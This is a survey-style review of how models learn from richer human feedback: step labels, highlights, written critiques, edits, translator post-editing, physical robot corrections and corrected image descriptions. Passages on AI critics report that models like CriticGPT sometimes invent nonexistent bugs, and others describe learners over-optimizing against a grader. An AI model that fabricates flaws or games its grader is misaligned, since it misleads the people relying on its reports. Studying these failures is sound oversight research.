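*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone. Outcome feedback was enough to keep wrong final answers rare, and it needed fewer labels. Feedback on steps, or something that approximated it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning itself. The paper recommends rewarding outcomes when they can be checked reliably and completely, and using process feedback otherwise. In education, for example, the reader wants the steps as well as the answer.

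Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. *StepWiser* (2025) says that PRM800K required intensive annotation of every step, which is generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets, and that later research focused on automating the labeling.

The most common automatic method is Monte Carlo estimation. A program stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed after step 3 but only 1 of 8 after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. The labels are noisy, as *SCAN* (2025) points out. A model can recover from a wrong step, or fail after a correct one because the rest of the problem is hard. The labels also depend on the model that finishes the solutions, whereas human labels, the survey notes, don't tie the reward model to one particular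 model.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) directly compares human labels with two automatic kinds. It trained process reward models on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K, on 860,000 examples that a large language model had judged step by step, and on an even larger set with Monte Carlo labels. The ranking depended on the test:

| Source of step labels | Finding errors in solutions (ProcessBench) | Choosing the best of eight solutions |
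|---|---|---|
| People | Best | Worst (64.9) |
| Language model as judge | Second | Second (65.3) |
| Monte Carlo estimation | Worst | Best |

Human labels were the most useful for finding errors, even though there were far fewer of them. The second test counts only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of reaching that answer, so it isn't surprising that they did best. Scores for human and language model labels differed by only 0.4 points. If only the final answer matters and a program can check it, these results give little reason to pay people to label steps. The case for human labels is stronger when the reasoning also has to be right.

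Automatic methods have continued to reduce the need for human input. *StepWiser* trains its judge on step labels that come from checking final answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes training without step labels or known answers. Both concern reasoning with definite steps, where what counts as a mistake doesn't depend on the reader. They provide little evidence about marks on a tedious paragraph or a one-sided summary, which depend on what readers want.

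### What an unmarked passage means

A rationale explains a person's judgement about an input, and a span mark locates an error in an output. Deleting "the romance was enchanting" from a film review makes the review weaker evidence for its label, and the classifier learns which words to rely on. Deleting an invented date from a summary improves the summary, and the language model can learn not to write such dates. Both methods can learn from a pair of texts that differ only in the marked passage. Jason Eisner worked on both the film-review research and the study by CH-Wang and colleagues.

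Highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on the film reviews, whereas marking added only 9 per cent for long answers. Classifying a review took only half a minute to two minutes, so highlighting several phrases added a lot of time by comparison.

Overlooked passages also affect the two kinds of mark differently. Annotators of the film reviews were told they didn't have to find every reason, and the extra constraints apply only to highlighted phrases. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier did about as well with a random share of the highlights in every review as with all the highlights in the same share of reviews. The reward models of Wu and colleagues are trained to treat an unmarked sentence as free of errors. If a worker misses an invented date, the sentence becomes a training example of good writing, and the reward model may later give +1 to others like it. Rewriting only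 the disliked passages avoids this problem, which is why CH-Wang and colleagues could use marks on which their annotators had almost no exact agreement.

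## Reasons and critiques in natural language

People can highlight only words that are in the text, but they can easily write down a reason that depends on missing words. For example, someone may decide that two people in a news sentence are not married because neither "husband" nor "wife" appears. Turning a written reason into a change in the learner is harder. Researchers first wrote grammars to do this, and later used language models.

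### Sentences parsed into labelling rules

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built a system called BabbleLabble for finding relations in text, such as whether two people are married. An annotator labels a sentence and adds a reason, for example that "his wife" comes right before the second name. The system then goes through four steps:

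1. A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates turns the reason into every labelling rule it might mean. "Right before" could mean "immediately before", but the parser also tries "right" in the sense of "to the right". It can skip words it doesn't recognise.
2. Filters discard bad candidates. A rule must give the annotator's own example the annotator's label, which eliminates "to the right" here. The filters also discard rules that label everything the same way or duplicate another rule, and they keep at most one rule per explanation.
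3. The remaining rules vote on thousands of unlabelled sentences, abstaining where they don't apply. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it conflicts with the others, then combines the votes into a probability for each sentence.
4. An ordinary classifier learns from these probabilities.

The researchers tested it with 30 explanations per task:

| Task | Candidate rules (share correct) | Rules kept (share correct) | F1 | Labels needed for the same F1 |
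|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these people married? | 156 (10%) | 19 (84%) | 50.1 | 3,000–10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 102 (23%) | 28 (89%) | 42.3 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Does this kinase act on this protein? | 122 (14%) | 20 (85%) | 47.3 | 150–300 |

Most of the parser's candidates were wrong, and 23 of the 90 explanations left no rule. When an explanation produced no correct rule, it was usually because the parser didn't recognise the wording, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y". Only 4 per cent of these failures involved a concept missing from the grammar, and 2 per cent were the annotator's mistake.

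These failures did little harm. When the researchers replaced the parser's output with perfect parses made by hand, average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. When they instead removed the filters, it fell to 31.2. Perfect parses may help so little because the reasons people give are often not the best rules. For 57 per cent of the correctly parsed rules, the researchers found a more accurate rule that differed in one element. For example, one annotator's reason was that "husband" came right before the first person's name. That rule was right only 13.6 per cent of the time, but the same rule with the second person's name was right 66.2 per cent of the time.

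The way the classifier used the rules mattered more. Average F1 was 46.6 when the rules were used to label new text, but 37.1 when they were extra features in a classifier trained on the 30 labelled examples. In Stumpf and colleagues' study, the students' keywords had also helped the email classifier most when they were used to label new examples.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations make training 5 to 100 times faster, but this compares the number of explanations with the number of labels, not the time they took. Writing 30 explanations took as long as giving 60 labels, so the saving in time is about half as large, at least 50-fold for married couples and about 2.5-fold for proteins. Labels were at a particular disadvantage in the married couples task because only 8 per cent of the sentences described a married couple, so 30 random labels would include only two or three such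 sentences. Both methods also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples to tune their settings. The explanations for the disease task were English translations of rules that other researchers had written as code, so they don't show what an annotator would write unprompted.

Later systems relied less on hand-written grammars. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) used a text-to-text language model to write the labelling rules. It also cites work by Murty and colleagues in which one explanation improved a classifier about as much as 13 to 30 labelled examples did.

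### Training on the revised answer

A large language model needs no grammar to read a comment. If someone puts the comment in its prompt, it can revise its answer straight away, but its parameters stay the same and it may repeat the fault in the next conversation. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, found a simple way to make the improvement last. With the bridge summary, it would work like this:

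1. The model summarises the article and includes the invented date.
2. A person writes, "The article gives no date for the vote, so take it out."
3. A language model reads the article, the summary and the comment, and writes several revised summaries.
4. A program picks the revision that seems to follow the comment best.
5. Fine-tuning makes that revision more probable when the model sees only the article.

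The loss in the last step is −log P(revision | article). The input doesn't include the comment, so the model has to learn to write the better summary from the article alone.

In 2022, researchers themselves wrote 100 comments on summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model fine-tuned on the corrected drafts to the Reddit users' own 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points because there were only 100 test posts. The experiment did not include a model trained on comparisons.

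The larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used hired annotators to work through 5,000 posts. For each post, they compared two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The annotation and evaluations cost $40,000 in total. To choose among five revisions, the program asked a language model whether each one followed the comment, and scored it by P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

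| Source of the summary | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| Existing instruction-following model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The figures are lower than in 2022 partly because the annotators wrote better summaries than the Reddit users. People preferred the annotators' summaries 72 per cent of the time. The earlier result was also not repeated, as the model fine-tuned with 100 comments did worse than the existing instruction-following model. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that this was because they had often stated in their own comments what the summary should contain, while the hired annotators' comments were more varied.

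The reward model in the last row learned from the comparisons. Used by itself to pick the best of 64 summaries from the existing model, it beat every fine-tuned model, including the one trained on revisions. This comparison of the two kinds of feedback is uneven, because one system wrote 64 summaries for each post and the other wrote one. The paper also doesn't report separately how long it took to write a comment and to make a comparison. The combined result is more informative. Comments improved the summaries the model wrote, comparisons helped choose among them, and using both worked better than using either alone, though this result came from a separate round of judging.

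When the language model was asked to improve a summary without any comment, people preferred its revision to the original 59.4 per cent of the time. With the comment, this rose to 63.9 per cent, so about two-thirds of the comments' apparent benefit over an even split came from asking for a second draft. CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten passages lacked this control. Selecting among five revisions raised the figure from 63.9 to 69.1 per cent. The comments had a clearer effect on the fault they described, which revisions fixed 49.6 per cent of the time with the comment and 30.8 per cent without it.

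### Comments on failed programs

Computer programs are easier to test than summaries. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used short Python exercises and a model with 6.1 billion parameters. For each exercise the model had failed in all 30 attempts, annotators picked one faulty program, explained what was wrong, and corrected it with as few changes as possible. In one example, the program added up the three smallest numbers in a list, and the annotator pointed out that it should have added up the three smallest positive numbers.

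At first, the model fixed the program in only 2 per cent of attempts when given such a comment. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model to make repairs, using 44 comments paired with the annotators' corrections. This copy repaired at least one program for 78 of the remaining 128 exercises (61 per cent). The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on one working repair for each of those 78 exercises.

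| What the model learned from | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26% |
| The exercises' official solutions | 22% |
| Repairs based on another model's comments | 19–25% |
| The annotators' own corrections | 33% |
| Repairs based on the annotators' comments | 36% |

Official solutions may have helped less because they were less like the programs the model already wrote. The 3-point lead over the annotators' corrections is small for a test of 100 exercises, and the method needed some of those corrections to train the repair model. Writing the comment and correction for each program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on comparisons.

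The content of the comments mattered. Shuffling them so that each went with the wrong program cut the share of exercises the untrained model could repair within ten attempts from 13.8 to 4 per cent. The quality of the comments mattered too. A version of InstructGPT wrote comments about a third as long as people's. In a sample of 50, it found nothing to fix in 14 per cent of the faulty programs and gave irrelevant advice on 8 per cent, while the people never did either. But the repair model succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs.

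The summarisation and programming results both come from an earlier generation of models. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models could remove specified offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, and the next largest version 8.7 per cent. Within two years, researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model revising its own answers in response to comments. Models also came to write many of the comments. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, a language model criticised answers using principles written by people. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) trained a small feedback model to pick out behaviour worth imitating in instruction-following tasks, so that the learner could improve without further use of a large model.

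### Teaching a grader with written assessments

When a model imitates revisions, each comment improves only one answer, but a reward model trained on the comments can apply them to every later answer. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using tasks that an expert can judge well but a program can't check.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed assessment of each output and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The reward model, or grader, was based on the same small model as the learner.

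Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which Ye and Benton treat as the most that training could achieve. The methods that need fewer expert judgements use the grader for most of the scoring. The learner trains against the grader for a while, the expert assesses a sample of the learner's current outputs, and the researchers update the grader before training continues.

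| How the grader or prompt used the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader received only the expert's instructions | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| A program revised the learner's prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Grader received rubrics based on the assessments | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the expert samples | About 35%, with a thirtieth |
| Grader trained on the assessments | About 80% with as little as a twentieth, 100% with a third | 100% with a tenth |

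To write the rubrics, a strong language model compared the expert's and the grader's assessments of ten outputs, then wrote instructions to bring the grader closer to the expert. The researchers generated several rubrics and used the three that produced the closest agreement with the expert. Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization. With Haiku 4.5, the rubrics gave no improvement, since a grader with the original instructions already recovered 39 per cent. Putting complete assessments in the grader's prompt as examples mostly didn't help, except with Qwen3-8B when each story topic had its own examples.

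Training the grader's parameters worked much better. The grader learned to write out the expert's whole assessment before giving a score. The first batch had to contain between 3,000 and 20,000 assessments, because the grader's agreement with the expert got worse before it got better.

Two further experiments with Qwen3-8B examined what the written assessments added to the scores. In one, the grader learned to predict only the scores, from as many outputs as the largest experiment with full assessments had used. The learner began to over-optimize within 200 steps in every round, much sooner than with the grader trained on full assessments. But the scores-only grader also produced a number directly, without writing an assessment first, so it's unclear how much of its weakness came from training without the written assessments and how much from scoring without reasoning first.

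The other experiment removed the expert's scores. The grader assessed an output while seeing the expert's written feedback, then learned to write the same kind of assessment without it. Scheurer and colleagues used the same method for summaries. Training the grader this way recovered about 80 per cent of the gain, as did training it on an equal amount of data that included scores. In this setting, the written feedback evidently contained most of what the grader needed. Ye and Benton did not test a grader trained on comparisons, so the saving is relative to an expert who scores every output, not to ordinary RLHF.

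### When a grader is good enough to train against

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell in advance whether a grader would help. They use its advantages, meaning its score for each output minus its average for the same prompt. After a small training step, the expert's average score should change by roughly

step size × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

Suppose the expert gives two stories 70 and 50, and the grader gives them 62 and 58. The advantages are +2 and −2, and the average product of the expert's score and the advantage is (140 − 100) / 2 = 20. This is positive, so training should help, even though the grader's scores are much closer together than the expert's. If the grader had swapped its two scores, the result would be −20.

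In practice, graders that agreed better with the expert usually produced better learners, but the formula often predicted an improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherent or very long answers can make quality drop suddenly, which a formula for small steps would not predict.

Agreement also declined as the learner changed, so the timing of the feedback mattered. A fresh copy of the model did not reach the full gain when trained with a grader that had seen only the untrained model's stories, but it did with graders updated once or twice with later stories. Choosing outputs for the expert to assess because the grader was most uncertain about them, or disagreed most with the expert, produced prompts no better than choosing at random. In Druck and colleagues' work on text classifiers, by contrast, asking about the right features produced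 much of the gain.

Feedback from human experts may not give the same savings. Opus follows written instructions about what makes a good story, and can write thousands of long assessments without getting tired. If a researcher took 20 minutes to assess an experiment plan, the smallest first batch of 3,000 would take 1,000 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

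### Changing the prompt or the first attempt

The second row of the table above is based on GEPA, a method by Agrawal and colleagues. A language model reflects in writing on the feedback on outputs, then revises the prompt that produced them. The model's parameters never change, so this works even for a model that the user can't train, and anyone can read the new prompt. Ye and Benton note that such methods can sometimes beat training with far fewer attempts. They list Feedback Descent, by Lee and colleagues, as another method that improves outputs through written feedback without training the model. But in Ye and Benton's own results, hundreds or thousands of expert assessments didn't improve Qwen3-8B's stories, probably because a better prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has.

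Other recent methods do change the parameters. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model answer a question, read a critique and try again. It then trains the model, without the critique, to be more likely to give the good second attempts as first attempts. The basic idea is the same as that of Scheurer and colleagues, but this method uses reinforcement learning, which can give each revised answer its own weight.

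Training on revisions made after a critique is most useful when first attempts almost always fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 first attempts, but in 40 of 100 attempts after a critique. A method that only rewards correct first attempts has two successes to learn from, while one that also uses the revisions has 40 more. But if the critique reveals the answer, the revision may be correct without showing the model how to find it by itself.

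### Comments applied too widely

A comment such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" is meant only for certain situations. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that models often apply such feedback where it doesn't belong. After that comment, a model might also remove emojis from messages to friends. Similarly, a model that had learned from the comment on the bridge summary might leave out dates that the article does give.

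Their method, C3PO, uses a language model to work out where the comment applies. One of their examples asks for answers to specific Python coding questions to contain only code, with no explanation. GPT-4 generates three things: categories of relevant requests, requests to which the comment applies ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), and requests that merely look similar ("Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"). The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The model then answers everything as usual and, where the comment applies, also writes a revised answer that follows it. Training minimises

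DPO loss on the relevant requests + λ₁ × imitation loss on the unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on the similar-looking ones

The first term treats each revised answer as the winner of a comparison with the original. The other two keep the model close to its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they do so. The method thus turns a single sentence from a person into a set of artificial comparisons and examples of what should stay the same.

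The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50 comments they wrote themselves and 50 from GPT-4. For relevant requests, a score of 1 means the new answer follows the comment much better than the original answer, and 0 means no change. For other requests, the score is the size of the change in either direction, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Relevant requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
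| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the comment in the prompt had the strongest wanted effect, but also a large unwanted one, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the comment only when it applied. Compared with prompting, C3PO had about a sixth less of the wanted effect and 70 per cent less of the unwanted one. DPO without the two extra terms did worst, changing answers more where the comment didn't apply than where it did. CH-Wang and colleagues also had trouble using DPO on lightly edited answers.

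Stephan and colleagues also combined comments by training a separate small set of extra parameters for each one, then adding two sets together. Across ten pairs of comments, the combined model followed both comments about as well as separate models had followed each one. Results from pairs are weak evidence of how the method would work with hundreds of comments, some of which might conflict.

A deeper problem is that the person never said where the comment applies. GPT-4 guessed, and it also scored most of the answers, so the method could do well in this test while misreading what the person wanted. Word weights in the email classifiers had a cruder form of the same problem. With a sentence, the person can at least say where the comment applies, if they think to do so.

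### Critiques that help a person judge

A critique can also go to the person evaluating an answer. It may change which answer the person prefers or what score they give, and that judgement can be used for training in the usual way. The critique itself then has no direct effect on the model's parameters.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to imitate written critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones planted in deliberately misleading summaries. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluators found flaws "much more often" with this help. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could improve their own summaries by using critiques they had written of them. But the researchers'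 measurements suggest that even large models may be able to detect flaws that their critiques leave out, so a critique that lists no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train a critic for computer code, which OpenAI called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a program was supposed to open files only from a safe folder, and checked this by looking at how the file's path began. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get round the check with a similarly named folder. A path starting with "/safedir-old", for instance, also starts with "/safedir".

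On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. Human evaluators also found that the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Such missed errors are a serious problem for any reward model trained on unaided judgements, whatever the feedback channel, because reviewers can't penalise a fault they never saw.

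But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. The number of real bugs found is therefore not enough to judge a critic, since one that flagged every line would find them all. The 63 per cent preference is not enough either, because a reviewer may prefer a critique for being thorough or confident, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done with answers.

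Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. OpenAI reports that people with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people without it. According to AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024), reviewers who used it outperformed unaided reviewers 60 per cent of the time, so in many cases the help made no difference or did harm.

The harm from an invented flaw depends on whether the critique is used to repair an answer or to judge it. In the programming experiment of Chen and colleagues, a false comment would usually lead to a repair that failed the tests, and the researchers trained only on repairs that passed. A reviewer who believes a false critique marks down a correct answer, and that rating enters the training data as the reviewer's own judgement. Stories and summaries have no such tests, so a false comment on them can do lasting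 damage in either use.

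## Corrections and edits

Suppose the bridge summary begins "The council voted on 12 March to close the bridge", and a reviewer notices that the date is invented and deletes "on 12 March". This edit gives the learner a better summary, a comparison between the old and new versions, and the location of the change, but few training methods use all three.

### What one deletion teaches

Imitation uses only the edited version. Scheurer and colleagues, for example, trained on revised summaries, and Chen and colleagues on corrected programs. The date doesn't appear in the edited summary, so training can only reduce its probability indirectly. Suppose after "The council voted", the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6 and "to" a probability of 0.3. Training makes "to" more probable, and since the probabilities add up to 1, "on" usually becomes less probable. But training also reinforces every other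 word in the summary, even though the model wrote those words and the reviewer merely left them alone.

A reward model or DPO can instead train on the edit as a comparison in which the edited version beats the original. DPO widens the gap between the two versions' probabilities, relative to the starting model. Both versions begin with "The council voted", and the model gives these words the same probability in each, so they cancel out of the loss. The loss then depends on the choice between "on 12 March to" and "to", and on small differences in the probabilities of the later words, which follow different text in each version. Coactive learning also compares the two versions, using their feature values.

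A program locates an edit by aligning the two versions and finding the words that changed. It can then penalise "on 12 March" directly, as with a marked span, or give those three words more weight in the comparison. An insertion is harder to use as a mark, because the original contains no words to penalise.

### Translators and machine drafts

Much of the evidence on how people edit comes from translation, where correcting a machine's output is called *post-editing*. A survey, *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, describes post-editing as common because machine translations were generally still far from publishable quality. Professional translators can work faster from a good machine translation than from scratch, but repairing a poor one is unproductive.

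For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Green, Heer and Manning hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, some from scratch and some starting from a Google Translate draft, which they could change or delete. Crowdworkers then compared the translations of each sentence in pairs.

Editing took less time than translating from scratch in all three languages, and the crowdworkers ranked the edited translations higher. The evidence for better quality was weakest in German. Green and colleagues mainly tested whether these differences were statistically significant. To show how large the differences might be, they cite company trials in which editing reduced translation time by 40 to 45 per cent at Adobe and by 74 per cent at Autodesk. Neither company reported significance tests.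 A third company, Tilde, also saved time, but its edited translations contained more errors.

The benefit varied between people, and six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without a draft. Opinions of machine translation were also a poor guide to its usefulness. One translator, who didn't know the drafts came from Google, wrote that they were far better than Google's.

The edited translations stayed closer to the drafts than the translations from scratch did. Crowdworkers also preferred them, so staying close to a draft isn't necessarily a fault. But a ranking of whole sentences can't show how many of the draft's mistakes survived. The experiment also compares editing with just one alternative, translating from scratch, while someone collecting feedback for a model could ask for much less, such as a mark on each wrong word.

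### Marking a mistake or correcting it

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking wrong words with writing full corrections. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

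Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. It also took about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. (The paper's conclusion says that marking took "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is much more than these measurements support.)

People also changed more than twice as many words when correcting as they marked when marking. They left 26 per cent of sentences unmarked, but only 0.3 per cent unedited. In one case the machine had translated "It was a thick forest" with the wrong German adjective. The editor fixed the adjective but also replaced "Es war" ("It was") with a longer phrase that meant the same. A learner that treats every edit as a correction would count "Es war" as a mistake.

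People could not use marks to show that a word was missing or that words were in the wrong order. They also agreed less about how much of a sentence to mark than about how much to correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections.

The researchers then trained the translation model further on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. To learn from marks, the model treated its own translation as the training text, but with a weight on each word:

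objective = sum over words of (weight × log P(word | source sentence and earlier words))

Unmarked words had a weight of 0.5 and marked words −0.5, so training made the marked words less probable. An earlier scheme gave marked words a weight of 0, so the model learned nothing from them directly. The model learned from corrections by imitating the corrected translation.

The table compares the results with independent human translations. TER measures how many changes it would take to turn the model's translation into the human one, so lower is better. BLEU measures the overlap between them, so higher is better.

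| What the model learned from | TER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| All the corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| Marks | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Marks placed at random | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the share of words corrected | 57.4 | 24.6 |

Marks and corrections did equally well on both measures, although a third measure slightly favoured corrections. All the marks took about as much effort to collect as a fifth of the corrections, and they did better than that fifth on both measures. Marks therefore seem the better use of an annotator's time, at least on a large enough project. Kreutzer and colleagues found that marks became more efficient once annotators had spent about five and a half hours in total.

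The result in the last row weakens the case for both methods. Reducing each correction to a single number for the whole sentence discards the location of the mistakes and the better wording, yet the model improved just as much. Even random marks helped a little, so some of the improvement may have come simply from further training on the language of TED talks. The automatic measures could also have hidden an advantage for corrections, because they penalise wording that differs from one human translation even when it is just as good.

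Three bilingual judges compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model. They preferred the model trained on corrections in 49 per cent of cases and the original in 35 per cent. For the model trained on marks, the figures were 43 and 36 per cent. Each comparison used only 120 translations, so the small advantage of corrections over marks is uncertain.

People's preferences between marking and correcting were also mixed. When they could choose, they marked 62 per cent of sentences, but 60 per cent of the people said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and so earned them more per hour.

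A person can also mark a mistake and have a language model rewrite the text, as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) tried this with wrongly translated terms. Without marks, the model classified its own translations as correct and did not fix them when instructed to. With human marks and similar examples in the prompt, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70 per cent of the edits correct. Training on these edits without checking them would therefore teach the model many new mistakes.

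### Pushing a robot's arm

People can correct a robot by pushing it, but robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing the arm down until the robot finishes.

Bajcsy, O’Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as information about what the person wants. Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as its length and its height above the table, and plans the path with the best score. When someone pushes the arm, the robot goes through three steps:

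1. It estimates the path the person intended, by spreading the effect of the push smoothly over the rest of the planned path.
2. It updates the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path), where α sets the size of the step.
3. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

This is almost the same rule that Shivaswamy and Joachims used for coactive learning. The main difference is that the robot has to infer the better version from a brief push, while an edited summary is already the better version.

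Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested the robot on three tasks, in which they had to make it keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. The learning robot came closer to the desired movement than a robot that always returned to its original path, and people spent significantly less time and force correcting it. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable. One person said the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" when pushed hard enough, and then did the task correctly.

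The ordinary robot couldn't learn at all, so the experiment shows that pushes contain useful information, but not that a robot learns more from them than from comparisons or demonstrations. The researchers also chose the desired movement for each task and showed it to participants beforehand, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted while the arm was moving.

### Learning one feature at a time

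Each task in that experiment required the robot to learn only one weight. Pushing an arm down towards the table can also tilt the cup, and a robot that treats the whole push as deliberate will learn that the person wants both changes. A follow-up paper by Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, addresses this problem. Its abstract, quoted in CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), points out that real users don't provide optimal corrections. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.)

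The solution is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and a push lowers the cup's height by 0.4 while increasing its tilt by 0.1. With α = 1, the ordinary rule reduces the weight for height by 0.4 and raises the weight for tilt by 0.1. The robot then starts to favour a tilted cup, and the person has to push again to undo this. The one-feature rule also reduces the weight for height by 0.4 but doesn't change the weight for tilt. This works as long as accidental changes are usually smaller than intended ones.

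Twelve people tried both rules in two tasks. The robot began with the wrong weight for height only in one task, and with the wrong weights for both height and tilt in the other. In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction for both features. When both weights were wrong at the start, it also produced final weights closer to the correct ones. People felt that they had less to undo with the one-feature rule.

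When only height was wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned the cup's orientation more accurately but its height less accurately. This may be because, when a push changed the tilt more than the height, the one-feature rule discarded the intended height change and learned only from the accidental tilt. The rule also made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed, so while it improved what the robot learned, it did not clearly save them effort.

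Text edits can also combine intended and accidental changes, but the one-feature rule wouldn't help with the bridge summary. Deleting the date lowers the count of dates and the count of invented dates by the same amount, so neither stands out as the one the reviewer cares about.

These robots also need someone to give them the right features in advance. If a person pushes the arm away from something that no feature describes, the robot can only account for the push by changing the weights of unrelated features. One remedy is for the robot to learn less from a push that none of its features explains well. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* instead learns a reward model from all three kinds of feedback in its title, without assuming prior information about the task.

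### Correcting descriptions of images

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used human edits to train a model that answers questions about images. Such models often describe things that aren't in the picture. Annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from the model Muffin, changing only the passages that were wrong. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41 per cent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 per cent positions and 17 per cent numbers.

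Yu and colleagues argue that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one has three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two separately written answers differ in all three ways. When a correction changes only the mistakes, the difference should consist mostly of the behaviour people want, so the model should need fewer examples.

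Their training method is a version of DPO that gives extra weight to corrected passages. It scores each version of an answer as

[sum of log P over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log P over corrected tokens] / (number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens)

where γ is greater than 1. Suppose the original bridge summary has 60 words besides the three-word date, each word is one token, and γ is 5. The date then accounts for 15 of 75 parts of the score, or 20 per cent. Without the extra weight, it would account for 3 of 63, or about 5 per cent. Training otherwise works like ordinary DPO, with the corrected version as the winner.

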